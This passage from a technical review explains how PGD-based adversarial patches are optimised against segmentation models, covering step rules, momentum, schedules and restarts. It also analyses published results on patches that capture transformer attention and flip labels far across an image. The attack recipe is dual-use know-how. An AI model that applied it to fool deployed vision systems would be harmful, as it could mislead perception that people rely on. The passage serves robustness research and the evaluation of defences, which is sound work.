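1. Initialise: draw every colour value of the patch $p$ at random between 0 and 1, and set a running sum of gradients $u$ to zero.
2. Paste the patch into the image: $\hat{x}=A(x,p,l)$.
3. Run the model on $\hat{x}$ to get the logits $z_{ijk}$.
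4. Sum the loss over the pixels: $L=\sum_{i,j}\ell_{ij}$.
5. Back-propagate from $L$ to the input, which gives $\partial L/\partial\hat{x}$.
6. Keep only the patch's part of the gradient: $g=M_l\odot\partial L/\partial\hat{x}$.
7. Update the momentum: $u\leftarrow\mu u+g$.
8. Step: $p\leftarrow p+a_t\,d(u)$, where $a_t$ is the step size at iteration $t$ and $d$ is a rule that turns $u$ into a direction.
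9. Clip: set values of $p$ below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.
10. Go back to line 2 until $T$ steps are done.

Line 6 is exact. The pasting formula multiplies $p$ by the mask $M_l$, so the derivative of $\hat{x}$ with respect to $p$ is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and the chain rule gives $g$. For a 51 × 51 patch on a 512 × 512 image, that leaves 7,803 numbers, about 1% of the full gradient. The loss in line 4 still covers the whole image, so labels far from the patch can affect its update.

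Swin's first stage divides such an image into 16,384 tokens, and the patch overlaps between 169 and 196 of them, depending on its alignment. The patch affects the rest of the label map only through those tokens. The model's parameters stay fixed. Each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass, so a 1,000-step run for one image and one location takes 1,000 of each.

Line 3 is easy to get wrong because segmentation software usually subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation before the image enters the network. The attacker has to include this normalisation in line 3 and apply lines 8 and 9 to the unnormalised colour values. With the constants most people use for models pretrained on ImageNet, red values from 0 to 1 become about −2.1 to 2.2. Clipping the normalised values to the range from 0 to 1 would exclude about three quarters of the legal shades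 of red.

### Projection onto a box

To project a point onto a set is to move it to the nearest member of the set. For a patch, the permitted set is a box, because each colour value may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. The squared distance between a candidate $q$ and a permitted patch $p$ is $\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$. Each colour value appears in only one term, so each term can be minimised separately:

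$$\Pi(q)_i=\min(1,\max(0,q_i))$$

The projection clips each value to the range from 0 to 1, so 1.004 becomes 1, −0.2 becomes 0, and 0.7 stays the same. *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch software library, applies the same idea to a classifier, with a box constraint that confines PGD's changes to one region of a photograph of a sports car.

The PGD that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018 keeps the altered image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. If $\varepsilon$ limits each colour value separately, projection is again a kind of clipping, but the interval depends on the original picture. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, a value of 0.5 has to stay between about 0.469 and 0.531. If $\varepsilon$ instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change $\delta$, projection shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it is longer:

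$$\delta\leftarrow\delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right)$$

When pixels share a perturbation budget, a large change to one leaves less for the others. In a patch, changing one pixel doesn't limit how much the others can change, and the car window's original colours don't affect which patches are allowed.

The box from 0 to 1 contains exactly the patches whose values all lie within 0.5 of mid-grey, so it is an $\varepsilon$-ball with $\varepsilon=0.5$. Papers on the older attacks often give step sizes as multiples of $\varepsilon$, which can be converted for a patch by substituting 0.5. Patch values also have a much wider range to move in. A step size of 0.01 reaches the edge of the 8/255 interval from its centre in four steps, but takes 50 steps to get from mid-grey to black or white.

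### From gradient to step

Kontár and Horváth describe two early ways of using the gradient. The Fast Gradient Sign Method keeps only the sign of each component, whereas the Fast Gradient Value method uses a scaled version of the raw numbers. PGD can do either in line 8, or it can first divide the gradient by some measure of its size. Suppose three colour values have gradients of 0.8, −0.02 and 0.1, and the step size is 0.01:

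| Rule | Step | Change to the three values |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $a\,u$ | 0.008, −0.0002, 0.001 |
| Divided by the largest component | $a\,u/\max_i\lvert u_i\rvert$ | 0.01, −0.00025, 0.00125 |
| Divided by the Euclidean length | $a\,u/\lVert u\rVert_2$ | 0.0099, −0.00025, 0.0012 |
| Signed | $a\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$ | 0.01, −0.01, 0.01 |

With raw gradients, the step length depends on the scale of the loss. If the attacker averages the loss over a 512 × 512 image instead of summing it, every step becomes 262,144 times shorter, although the attack is otherwise identical. Raw steps may also lengthen as the attack succeeds, because thoroughly misclassified pixels contribute the largest gradients under the multi-margin loss. This would work against a schedule meant to shorten the steps over the run.

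Both normalised versions fix the units and preserve the proportions between colour values. Their results are close in the table only because it has three values, one of them dominant. In a patch with 7,803 values, a vector of Euclidean length 1 has a root mean square component of about 0.011, so a step of 0.01 moves a typical value by about 0.0001. Dividing by the largest component instead moves at least one value by the full 0.01. Yuan and colleagues cap the change per PGD step at 0.005 in this way.

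Signed steps ignore the relative sizes of the gradients, so the second value in the table moves as far as the first, although its gradient is a fortieth as large. Of all the changes that move no value by more than $a$, the signed step gives the largest predicted increase in the loss. The gradient predicts an increase of $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, and each term is largest when $\delta_i=a\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. This suits a box, which limits each value separately. The prediction gets worse as the step gets longer because the gradient describes the loss only near the current patch.

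In experiments on $\varepsilon$-bounded attacks, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) found that raw gradients gave a stronger attack in the early steps, while signed PGD did well in the later ones, which the paper attributes to the larger changes that signing produces. The paper therefore used raw updates for the first two steps of a 100-step attack. It had carefully tuned the raw step size on those two steps, which helps the raw version. The gain may not carry over to a patch, because two steps are a small part of a 1,000-step run and the box is 16 times as wide as the interval for $\varepsilon=8/255$.

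### Momentum

A gradient describes the slope at one point, and after a step the slope may be quite different. Momentum smooths this out by adding up past gradients with decreasing weights. With $\mu=0.9$, line 7 amounts to

$$u_t=g_t+0.9\,g_{t-1}+0.81\,g_{t-2}+\dots$$

A gradient from ten steps ago has a weight of 0.35. If the gradient for some colour value is 1 at every step, $u$ builds up to 10. If it alternates between 1 and −1, $u$ eventually alternates between about 0.53 and −0.53. The consistent gradient therefore makes $u$ about 19 times as large in magnitude as the alternating one does.

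The benefit of momentum is easiest to see when a gradient keeps changing sign but has a consistent average direction. If the gradient for a colour value alternates between 1.1 and −0.9, it points slightly upwards on average, but signed steps without momentum move the value up and down by the same amount, with no net change. With momentum, $u$ alternates between about 1.53 and 0.47, so it is always positive and every step moves the value up.

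Under the raw rule, momentum changes the length of a step as well as its direction, and a steady gradient ends up moving the patch ten times as far per step. Under signing or normalisation, $a_t$ still sets the length. Anyone who adds momentum to an attack with raw gradients therefore also changes its step size, and may mistake one effect for the other.

Momentum can keep a value at the clipping limit after its gradient has reversed. Suppose a value has reached 1 and the gradient keeps pushing it upwards. The clip holds the value at 1, but $u$ continues to grow towards 10. If the gradient then reverses to −1, $u$ stays positive for six more steps, and the value leaves the limit only at the seventh. In a long run, this delay hardly matters early on, but near the end a value may leave the limit when the steps are already too short to move it far.

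### The length of the step

A signed attack with a constant step size can't settle on the best colour values. If the best setting for a value is 0.623 and the value climbs from 0.5 in steps of 0.01, it reaches 0.62 and then alternates between 0.63 and 0.62. In a patch, thousands of values can do this at once, and each changes the best setting of the others. A smaller constant step reduces the jitter but slows the attack. With a step of 0.001, a value needs all of a 1,000-step run to go from black to white.

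*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares constant step sizes from $\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/75$ in $\varepsilon$-bounded attacks of 150 iterations on small images. When $\varepsilon$ limited the change to each colour value, $\varepsilon/10$ did best on average. When it limited the Euclidean length of the whole change, the chosen step was $\varepsilon/4$, so the right step depends on the shape of the permitted set. For a patch with $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\varepsilon/10$ would be 0.05. This is a rough guide at best, since neither the images nor the models resemble a Swin on a street scene.

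A schedule begins with long steps and ends with short ones. The cosine schedule is

$$a_t=\frac{a_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The table uses $a_0=0.01$ and $T=1000$, and its last column gives the furthest that a colour value can still travel if every remaining step is signed and goes the same way:

| $t$ | Step size | Movement still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 250 | 0.0085 | 2.6 |
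| 500 | 0.005 | 0.91 |
| 750 | 0.0015 | 0.13 |
| 900 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 |

Over the full run, each value can move a total of about five times the range from 0 to 1, so it can reach any final value from any starting value. More than four fifths of that possible movement comes in the first half of the run. From about step 570 onwards, each step is smaller than 1/255, the gap between neighbouring shades in an 8-bit image. Over the last hundred steps, a value can shift by only about two shades in total.

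The step size schedule depends on the planned length of the run. At step 500 of a 1,000-step run, the step size is still 0.005 and the patch has not settled. A run planned for 500 steps would have reduced the step size to zero by then. The halfway point on a long attack's progress plot therefore does not show what an attacker with half the computing time could achieve.

The formula also doesn't depend on how the attack is going. Croce and Hein addressed this with Auto-PGD, which they presented in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and, at checkpoints spread over the run, halves it if the loss hasn't been rising fast enough. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found so far rather than the current one. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026)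 describes Auto-PGD as having an exploration phase and an exploitation phase, and notes that it includes a momentum term, which the original PGD lacks.

On a patch, $2\varepsilon$ would be 1, the full range from black to white. One signed step of that length sends every value with a nonzero gradient to exactly 0 or 1, so the patch becomes a pattern of at most eight colours (black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow). Auto-PGD would have to halve its step seven times to get below 0.01, where the cosine schedule in the table starts, so two attacks that are both called PGD can behave very differently. Auto-PGD's large steps aren't necessarily a flaw, because they let the search reach very different patches, and returning to the best patch limits the harm from a bad one.

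In Yuan and colleagues' comparison of ten patch attacks, their adaptation of AutoAttack outperformed PGD for every model and target. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes AutoAttack as a combination of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a loss based on differences between logits, and two attacks of other kinds. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) lists a Carlini–Wagner loss in place of cross-entropy. AutoAttack's advantage could therefore come from Auto-PGD's adaptive step, the choice of losses, or the larger number of attempts. To isolate the effect of the step, one would run the same loss from the same starting patches, once with the cosine schedule and once with Auto-PGD's halving.

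### Where the climb begins

PGD finds a patch that small changes no longer improve, but a much better patch may exist elsewhere. For example, if a patch had only one adjustable value, its brightness, the loss might have a low peak of 1 at brightness 0.2, a dip at 0.5 and a high peak of 3 at 0.9. Gradient ascent would reach the low peak from 0.4 and the high peak from 0.6. Small steps can't cross the dip, but a long early step might, which is another reason to begin with long steps. A real patch has thousands of values, so nobody can plot the loss over all of them, and the only practical way to check for a better peak is to start again from a different patch.

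A random start draws new colour values for each run. The attack can also start from the unaltered image, which is the zero perturbation in the PGD of *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. A patch attack could start from the car window as it is, but repeating the run would be pointless because the same start gives the same result, apart from rounding differences in the hardware. With random starts, the attacker can make several complete runs, called restarts, and keep the best patch.

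Restarts can greatly change an attack's success rate. If a single run succeeds 30% of the time and runs are independent, the best of ten succeeds about 97% of the time ($1-0.7^{10}$). The step-size comparison in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* shows the best of ten random starts for each setting. This is reasonable for a worst-case study, since a determined attacker would also keep the best run. However, the comparison gives little information about how reliably a single run works, and its results aren't comparable with those of an attack that had only one try.

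Restarts also affect how to interpret a failed attack. If PGD finds a patch that flips half the labels, anyone with the patch, the image and the model can confirm it with one forward pass, however poor the search was. A failure is more ambiguous because the model may be robust, or the search may have stopped at a poor local maximum or used the wrong step size. Some defences also cause gradient masking, making gradients uninformative without removing the weakness. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack partly for this reason.

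### A patch on a car's rear window

The attack on a Swin model by Yatsura and colleagues combines most of these parts. They fixed a patch on a car's rear window in a single ADE20K image, where it covered 1% of the image, and raised the multi-margin loss against the true labels. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps from a random patch, without restarts. The initial step size was 0.01, with a cosine schedule and a momentum rate of 0.9, so the step-size table above describes their run if they used signed steps.

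The patch changed the model's prediction for a large part of the image. Yatsura and colleagues present this at the start of their paper as the reason for wanting a certified defence, then test theirs against the patch.

In the first version of the paper, posted in September 2022, Yatsura and colleagues apply the same settings to Senformer, another transformer. The image comes from COCO-Stuff-10K, which has 171 classes. The patch is again on the rear window of a car, and it changes the predicted class of a large part of the image from "building-other" to "wall-other".

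The outside of a building is largely wall, so a person labelling the picture in a hurry might hesitate between "building-other" and "wall-other". An untargeted attack takes whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and the model may have only slightly preferred "building-other" to "wall-other" before the attack. A mislabelled building is still an error, and the patch was on a car, so it did not cause the error by covering the building. But changing "building" to "wall" over half a picture may be much easier than changing it to "sky". We could find out how much easier only by checking the logits from before the attack or by running a targeted attack with a dissimilar class.

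The paper plots the optimisation and shows the patch's effect at several iterations, but the text gives no numbers for either, so it is unclear exactly when the labels changed. The step-size schedule narrows down the timing a little. With signed steps, the patch could change colour substantially only in roughly the first half of the run, and any labels that flipped in the last hundred steps did so because of tiny adjustments. A rising loss would not show that more labels were changing, since the multi-margin loss can grow without any new label changes.

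The recipe omits several settings that affect the result: the margin of the loss, whether the loss is a sum or an average over the pixels, and whether the steps used signed, normalised or raw gradients. It also omits the share of flipped pixels, so "a big part" could be a quarter of the image or most of it.

If the steps were gradients divided by their Euclidean length, the whole run could move a 51 × 51 patch a Euclidean distance of at most 5. Spread over 7,803 colour values, that is a root-mean-square change of at most 0.057 per value, so the final patch would look almost the same as the random one it started from. Signed steps, or steps scaled by the largest component, fit an initial step size of 0.01 much better. Raw gradients remain possible, but then the effect of 0.01 depends on whether the loss was summed or averaged.

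Yatsura and colleagues name no public code for the attack. They took their models from mmsegmentation, an open library, so someone else could rebuild the target but would have to guess the missing settings. These guesses matter more for comparing the attack's strength with another's than for a rough repetition, since any patch that changes the predicted labels across much of the image confirms the basic claim.

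### From one picture to a claim about transformers

Yatsura and colleagues introduce the example by writing that earlier patch attacks on segmentation mostly targeted convolutional networks with a localised receptive field. They suggest that transformers may be more vulnerable if a patch can manipulate their global self-attention. Reading the Swin picture as confirmation requires several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

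Pasting the patch into the image and running the model shows beyond reasonable doubt that a harmful patch exists for this image and this model. This proof doesn't depend on trusting the optimiser or on trying more than one start. The formal threat model lets the attacker choose both the patch and its location to minimise a quality measure such as mIoU. This run used one location, one start and a substitute for the quality measure, so the damage it did is a lower bound on what the threat model permits for that image.

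It is less certain how much of the damage came from the optimisation, since the text reports no control with a plain or random patch. A random-patch control would have needed no extra forward passes. With a random start, the first forward pass already uses a random patch in the right place, so the attacker only has to count the labels that changed. I expect the count to be small, since random noise covering 1% of the image and placed on a car seldom changes the label of a building, but it should be reported with the result.

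One successful attack is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed on other images. Even if Yatsura and colleagues had picked this image at random, one success in one trial is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as low as 5%. They presumably picked an image that illustrates the problem well, which makes the example even less informative about frequency. Ruling out a success rate below 90% at the same confidence level would take 29 randomly chosen images without a failure, and one would first have to define success, for instance as flipping at least a fifth of the labels outside the patch.

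The global self-attention explanation fits Swin poorly, because Swin has only windowed attention. We can't tell from a flipped label on a building whether the patch's influence spread from window to window or through the decoder. Yatsura and colleagues report no attention weights for the attacked image.

A comparison with convolutional networks is also missing. A damaged label map from a transformer cannot show that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks, especially since Kontár and Horváth had already changed thousands of labels in a convolutional DeepLab V3 with a patch of 2 × 2 pixels. Yatsura and colleagues had two convolutional models, PSPNet and DeepLab v3, set up for their experiments on certified defence. Running the same 1,000 steps on those models, with the same picture and window, would have given at least a first comparison.

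## How a small patch changes labels far away

A patch on a car can change the label of a building only if the model passes information from one region to the other. In Segmenter's encoder, only attention moves information between positions. Swin also merges neighbouring tokens, and many decoders pool information from the whole image. Attention gives an attacker more control than pooling does, because the patch's content helps determine how much weight the patch receives, whereas pooling gives each position a fixed weight.

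### Taking over a weighted average

Suppose one token has a score of $s$ for some query, and the other $N-1$ tokens have a score of 0. Its share of that query's attention is

$$a=\frac{e^s}{e^s+N-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\ln\left((N-1)\,\frac{a}{1-a}\right)$$

If the other 1,023 of 1,024 tokens have equal attention scores, a patch token must score about 4.7 higher than them to receive a tenth of the attention, 6.9 higher to receive half and 9.1 higher to receive nine tenths. Just over half of that 9.1 lead is needed to reach the first tenth, while going from half to nine tenths takes only another 2.2.

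When a patch covers more tokens, each token can score lower and the patch still gets the same share of attention. A well-aligned 51 × 51 patch on a 512 × 512 image touches 16 of Segmenter's tokens, which together get half of the attention if each scores about 4.1 higher than the other tokens. A 150 × 150 patch in a corner touches 100 tokens, which get 9.8% of the attention when all scores are equal and half when each scores 2.2 higher than the rest.

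The patch can affect a distant token's new value $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ in two ways. It can change its own value vectors $v_j$ without changing the weights, or it can change its keys, which changes the weights $a_{ij}$. If 1,024 tokens have equal weights, one token's value must change by 1,024 units to move the average by one unit. If that token has half of the total weight, a change of two units is enough, and the clean tokens' combined weight also falls by about half.

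The layer then adds this average to the distant token. A token on the building now contains some information from the patch, which affects its key and value in the next layer. Other tokens can then receive information about the patch from the building token as well as from the patch itself.

### Through windows and pools

SegFormer also lets a patch affect distant labels directly. For a 512 × 512 image, each query attends to 256 merged keys. If one key scores about 5.5 and the others score zero, it receives half of the query's attention, wherever the query is in the image.

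Swin's windows block this direct route, so the patch's influence has to spread from window to window as the grid shifts. The table shows how the influence of a 51 × 51 patch at the left edge of a 512 × 512 image spreads through the smallest version of Swin, whose four stages have 2, 2, 6 and 2 blocks.

| Stage | Width of a window | Furthest column the patch can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 pixels | 68 |
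| 2 | 56 pixels | 136 |
| 3 | 112 pixels | 496 |
| 4 | 224 pixels | 512 (right edge) |

The patch's influence needs all ten blocks of the first three stages to get within 16 pixels of the right edge. Larger versions of Swin have 18 blocks in the third stage, and the influence crosses the whole image by the seventh of these. But the table shows only how far the influence can reach. At every step, the tokens in between mix the patch's information with their own, so to control a label at the far side, an attacker has to find a patch that still has an effect after repeated averaging. Capturing attention within a window is easier, since one token among 49 needs a score of only 3.9 to get half of the attention.

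The decoder may spread a patch's effect directly across the image. UPerNet, a decoder often used with Swin, averages the last stage's features over the whole image and over coarse grids, then passes these averages to every position. For a 512 × 512 image, the last stage has 256 positions. If the patch has changed four of them, those four carry 1.6% of the weight in the global average, and each has to change by 64 units to move the average by one. The patch can't increase that weight, because the weights in an average are fixed, but it can alter more positions through attention in the encoder, and those changes also enter the average.

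### Why one key can attract every query

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single token can capture the attention of nearly all queries. An attention score is the scalar product of a query and a key. This seems to make such capture unlikely if the queries point in all directions, because moving a key towards some of them moves it away from others.

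In trained transformers, the queries of a head often lie close together, and the keys form a separate cluster some distance away. If all the queries point roughly the same way, moving one key in that direction raises its score with all of them. Lovisotto and colleagues studied this with artificial tokens. They counted an attack as successful if one key received at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries. The token needed less change when they increased the scale of the query and key maps, the length of the vectors, or the distance of the tokens' mean from zero.

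They argue that real models meet these conditions. The largest singular value of the combined query and key maps measures how strongly these maps can amplify a change in a token. In the first layer of ViT-B, a vision transformer, training raised this value from 0.80 to 60.96. In the sixth layer, it was only 4.83.

An ordinary attack may still miss this weakness. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the token has half of the attention but about 0.001 when attention is spread equally over 1,024 tokens. The gradient is thus weakest at the start, before the token has captured much attention. On a single natural image, Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of an attention layer's gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. Signed steps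 don't correct this imbalance, because the two parts are added at each pixel before the sign is taken, and the larger part usually determines the sign.

Their remedy, Attention-Fool, adds a loss that acts on the scores before the softmax. For one head $h$ in layer $l$, with the patch at token $i^*$,

$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This is the average score that the patch's key gets from all $n$ queries. Its derivative with respect to each score is $1/n$, however little attention the patch gets. The attack combines these averages across heads and layers with a smooth maximum, $\log\sum e^{x}$, which favors a large increase in a few heads over a small increase in all of them. A variant raises only the score from the class token's query. The class token is an extra token that these classifiers use to label the whole picture.

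### What attention losses add

Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The 16 × 16 pixel patch sat in the top left corner and filled exactly one token. The table lists the percentage of images that each classifier still labelled correctly. DeiT-B is a vision transformer with a different training recipe, ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and "384" marks a model for larger images.

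| | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-B | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 80.6 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 13.5 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 55.1 |
| The same, with the class-token loss | 2.6 | 13.0 | 33.7 | n/a |
| PGD with cross-entropy and momentum | 3.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 49.0 |
| The same, with the class-token loss | 0.1 | 1.9 | 13.1 | n/a |

Momentum alone strengthens the attack about as much as the attention loss does on both ViT models, and much more on DeiT-B. So a better optimiser can find most of the weakness with plain cross-entropy. Adding the attention loss to momentum still helps, most clearly on ViT-B-384, where the patch covers only 0.17% of the image.

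Their experiment on DETR, an object detector with a convolutional front end followed by a transformer, comes closer to segmentation. The attacker tried to make the detector miss objects all over the picture, and the scoring ignored detections that lay mostly under the patch. On one version of DETR, a 64 × 64 patch trained with cross-entropy lowered the mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, from 54.41 to 31.76. A patch trained only to raise the attention scores in the first transformer layer lowered it to 2.05.

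That second attack optimized the attention loss alone, without using the model's output, so its results are the best evidence that capturing attention can by itself cause errors elsewhere in an image. However, cross-entropy alone did more damage in 3 of the 12 combinations of detector and patch size, and the experiment used only 100 images.

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead attacked the attention weights after the softmax. They chose the token that received the most attention in the fifth layer, then increased both the cross-entropy and the total attention that token received. The derivative of each weight $a$ with respect to its pre-softmax score is $a(1-a)$, so the attention term provides little gradient while the patch receives little attention.

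Adding the attention loss made the attack only slightly stronger. With one token under attack, DeiT-B labelled 22.12% of the images correctly under cross-entropy alone and 18.95% with the attention loss. To get that improvement, Fu and colleagues had to remove the part of the attention gradient that opposed the cross-entropy gradient. When they simply summed the two losses, the model still labelled 63.46% of the images correctly. So a patch can attract attention without causing an error, and optimizing too strongly for attention may make the attack less effective.

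In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) attacked DeiT and ResNet models of similar size without an attention loss. They trained both with the same recipe, so different training recipes do not confound the comparison. A patch on one of the 196 tokens fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet50 on 30.6%. With two tokens, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%.

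By contrast, when Gu and colleagues applied ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise to 96 of the 196 tokens, DeiT-small failed on 7.4% of the images and ResNet50 on 18.2%. Attention seems able to give little weight to corrupted tokens unless an attacker has optimised them to attract it.

In the paper's maps of the model's sensitivity, an optimised patch drew some of DeiT's attention, but most of it stayed on the object. The pixel with the largest gradient for the true class lay inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small, compared with 0.17% for ResNet50. The difference is clear, but the effect is far from the complete takeover in the paper's theoretical analysis, where the patch's weight is close to 1, so the attack apparently doesn't need to capture all of the model's attention to work.

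The patch also depended on the token grid. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) lists exact alignment with the grid as a requirement of these early attacks. In Gu and colleagues' test on DeiT-tiny, a finished patch had a fooling rate of 2.54% when moved sideways by one pixel and 29.15% when moved by 16 pixels, onto the next token. A one-pixel shift splits the pattern between tokens, so each token receives a piece that was not designed for it. When they optimised a patch for a random position from the start, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, so alignment helps the attacker but isn't essential. Alignment should matter even less for a 150 × 150 patch, which completely fills at least 64 of Segmenter's tokens wherever it is placed.

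All these models except DETR were image classifiers. An attacker can fool ViT or DeiT by misleading only the class token's query, but a segmentation model has to be misled separately at each of its 1,024 tokens. Fooling rates for classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how many labels would flip on a label map.

Yuan and colleagues adapted both attention losses to segmentation, and their results can be compared with plain cross-entropy at the same step size (an attack they call IPatch). Across three models and two targets, adding Attention-Fool's loss changed the attacker's score by −0.9 to +2.0 points, and adding Patch-Fool's loss changed it by −0.2 to +4.0 points. Another attack, MaxAttnDAG, which adds the patch's attention weight to DAG's loss, did worse than plain DAG in five of six cases.

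These small gains have at least two possible explanations. Optimizing with plain gradients may already draw attention to the patch when it is 150 pixels wide and starts with almost a tenth of the attention weight. Or the damage may spread mostly through the value vectors, so extra attention would add little to the attack.

### Receptive fields and eight segmentation models

Yuan and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by comparing how much of an image each model uses. They took the model's output at the central pixel, back-propagated it to the input and averaged the resulting map over 1,000 random ADE20K validation images. The map shows the effective receptive field, the part of the input that measurably influences that pixel. Their formula is

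$$\sum_{c}\frac{\partial Y_{H/2,\,W/2,\,c}}{\partial X}$$

where $X$ is the image and $Y$ the model's output for class $c$. They describe $Y$ as a probability, but that can't be quite right. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1 whatever the image contains, so the gradient of their sum is zero everywhere and the map would be blank. Presumably they used the logits.

The field was small for a model with a convolutional encoder (ConvNeXt), medium-sized for one with Swin, and almost as large as the image for one with ViT. Yuan and colleagues show these fields as pictures and don't report their widths. They then used DAG to attack the models with their usual 150 × 150 patch and the Permute and Strip targets. The table gives the mIoU with the attacker's target for these models and five others, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack.

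| Decoder/encoder | Main way of combining distant positions | Permute | Strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet/ConvNeXt | Convolution, pooling in the decoder | 5.86 | 4.67 |
| FCN/ResNet-101 | Convolution | 7.01 | 7.05 |
| FPN/PoolFormer | Pooling in place of attention | 9.57 | 9.47 |
| UPerNet/Swin | Attention in windows, pooling in the decoder | 20.81 | 16.52 |
| SeMask/Swin | Attention in windows | 29.25 | 26.11 |
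| Non-local/ResNet-50 | Convolution, then a global attention block | 40.42 | 38.66 |
| Segmenter/ViT | Global attention | 74.57 | 64.21 |
| UPerNet/DeiT | Global attention, pooling in the decoder | 79.16 | 85.11 |

The rows for ConvNeXt, SeMask and Segmenter come from the paper's table of receptive fields, and the others from its table of additional models. Its later table of defences has slightly different values for the same undefended models under the same attack: 70.41 for Segmenter under Permute, 30.60 for SeMask and 22.75 for UPerNet/Swin. It also has 28.66 instead of 38.66 for the non-local network under Strip, which looks like a typo in one of the tables. The models rank in the same order with either set of values.

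The scores at the top of the table may reflect no effect on distant labels. The patch covers 8.6% of the pixels in a 512 × 512 image, so an attack that controlled only the labels of those pixels would still match a small part of the target. Yuan and colleagues exclude the covered pixels from their pixel accuracy but don't mention doing so for mIoU.

Pixel accuracy is therefore the better measure of how far the patch's effect spreads. Under Permute, the undefended SegFormer's pixel accuracy fell from 82.10% to 7.57%, so wrong labels covered nearly the whole image. In the same table, the non-local network fell from 80.22% to 9.10%, SeMask/Swin from 82.96% to 34.53%, and UPerNet/Swin from 82.33% to 41.60%. The two Swin models lost about half or more of their correct labels, so their attention windows weakened the patch's influence but did not contain it.

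Yuan and colleagues also show attention maps. They write that attention links regions with related content in clean images, while in attacked images the patch influences every region, related or not. These maps are selected examples, but they come from segmentation models.

### Attention, or context in general?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that attention makes these models vulnerable. Among models with the same decoder, UPerNet, the Permute score rises from 5.86 for ConvNeXt to 20.81 for Swin and 79.16 for DeiT. All three pool globally in the decoder, so pooling alone did not let this attack spread far. This is a better test than comparing the first, fifth and seventh rows of the table, which can't establish the role of attention because those models differ in both encoder and decoder.

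The encoders still differ in ways other than attention, such as token size and training. Training can matter a good deal. Gu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on small images with different normalisation techniques but otherwise the same architecture. A patch fooled it on 51.3% of images when they used one technique and 71.1% when they used two.

The comparison between FCN and the non-local network comes closest to isolating the effect of attention. In mmsegmentation, the library whose training settings Yuan and colleagues followed, the non-local decoder is an FCN decoder with an attention block inserted. The score rises from about 7 for FCN to about 40 for the non-local network. Both encoders are ResNets, but FCN's has 101 layers and the non-local network's has 50. This difference in depth is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

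But the block adds both a connection between all positions and weights that depend on the image, and either could be responsible. PoolFormer doesn't separate them, because it replaces attention with pooling over small neighbourhoods, which removes both.

Results on convolutional networks suggest that a network can be vulnerable to distant changes without attention, as long as it uses context from a wide area of the image. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) tried to make networks label cars and other moving objects in Cityscapes images as part of the background, by changing only pixels some distance from those objects. When that distance was at least 100 pixels, the attack gave the desired label to 60% of the targeted pixels in PSPNet, which gathers context by pooling and has no attention. The rate was 65% in PSANet and 43%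 in DANet, which both use attention, and 0% in a plain FCN.

In that experiment the attacker could make small changes to all of the static background beyond the gap, a much larger area than a patch. Nakka and Salzmann also optimised a single rectangle of noise on 100 images, placed it in the centre of 400 others and counted the labels that changed:

| Share of the image covered | FCN | PSPNet (pooling) | PSANet (attention) | DANet (attention) |
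|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2% | 3% | 37% | 4% |
| 2.3% | 4% | 11% | 60% | 10% |
| 4.0% | 9% | 27% | 70% | 15% |
| 9.0% | 18% | 83% | 90% | 42% |

PSANet's results support the view that attention makes models more vulnerable, but DANet was no more vulnerable than PSPNet at 2.3% and much less vulnerable at 9.0%. Nakka and Salzmann attribute the vulnerability to the use of context in general, because the operations that let a network use distant evidence also spread the perturbation. However, UPerNet/ConvNeXt, which also uses pooling, resisted the attack in Yuan and colleagues' test. The two results may be compatible, since making a model predict specific classes that are absent from the image is harder than causing any error. Running both attacks on PSPNet and on UPerNet/ConvNeXt would test this explanation.

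MLP-Mixer, a classifier with global connections but no attention, offers a better way to separate the effect of attention from that of reach. It cuts the image into squares as ViT does, but combines them with learned weights that stay the same for every image. Gu and colleagues found that a one-token patch fooled it on 31.36% of images, close to the 30.6% for ResNet50 and about half the rate for DeiT-small. This favours the explanation that attention is vulnerable because the patch can change its weights. However, the Mixer was larger than DeiT-small, and none of these studies included the same test on label maps.

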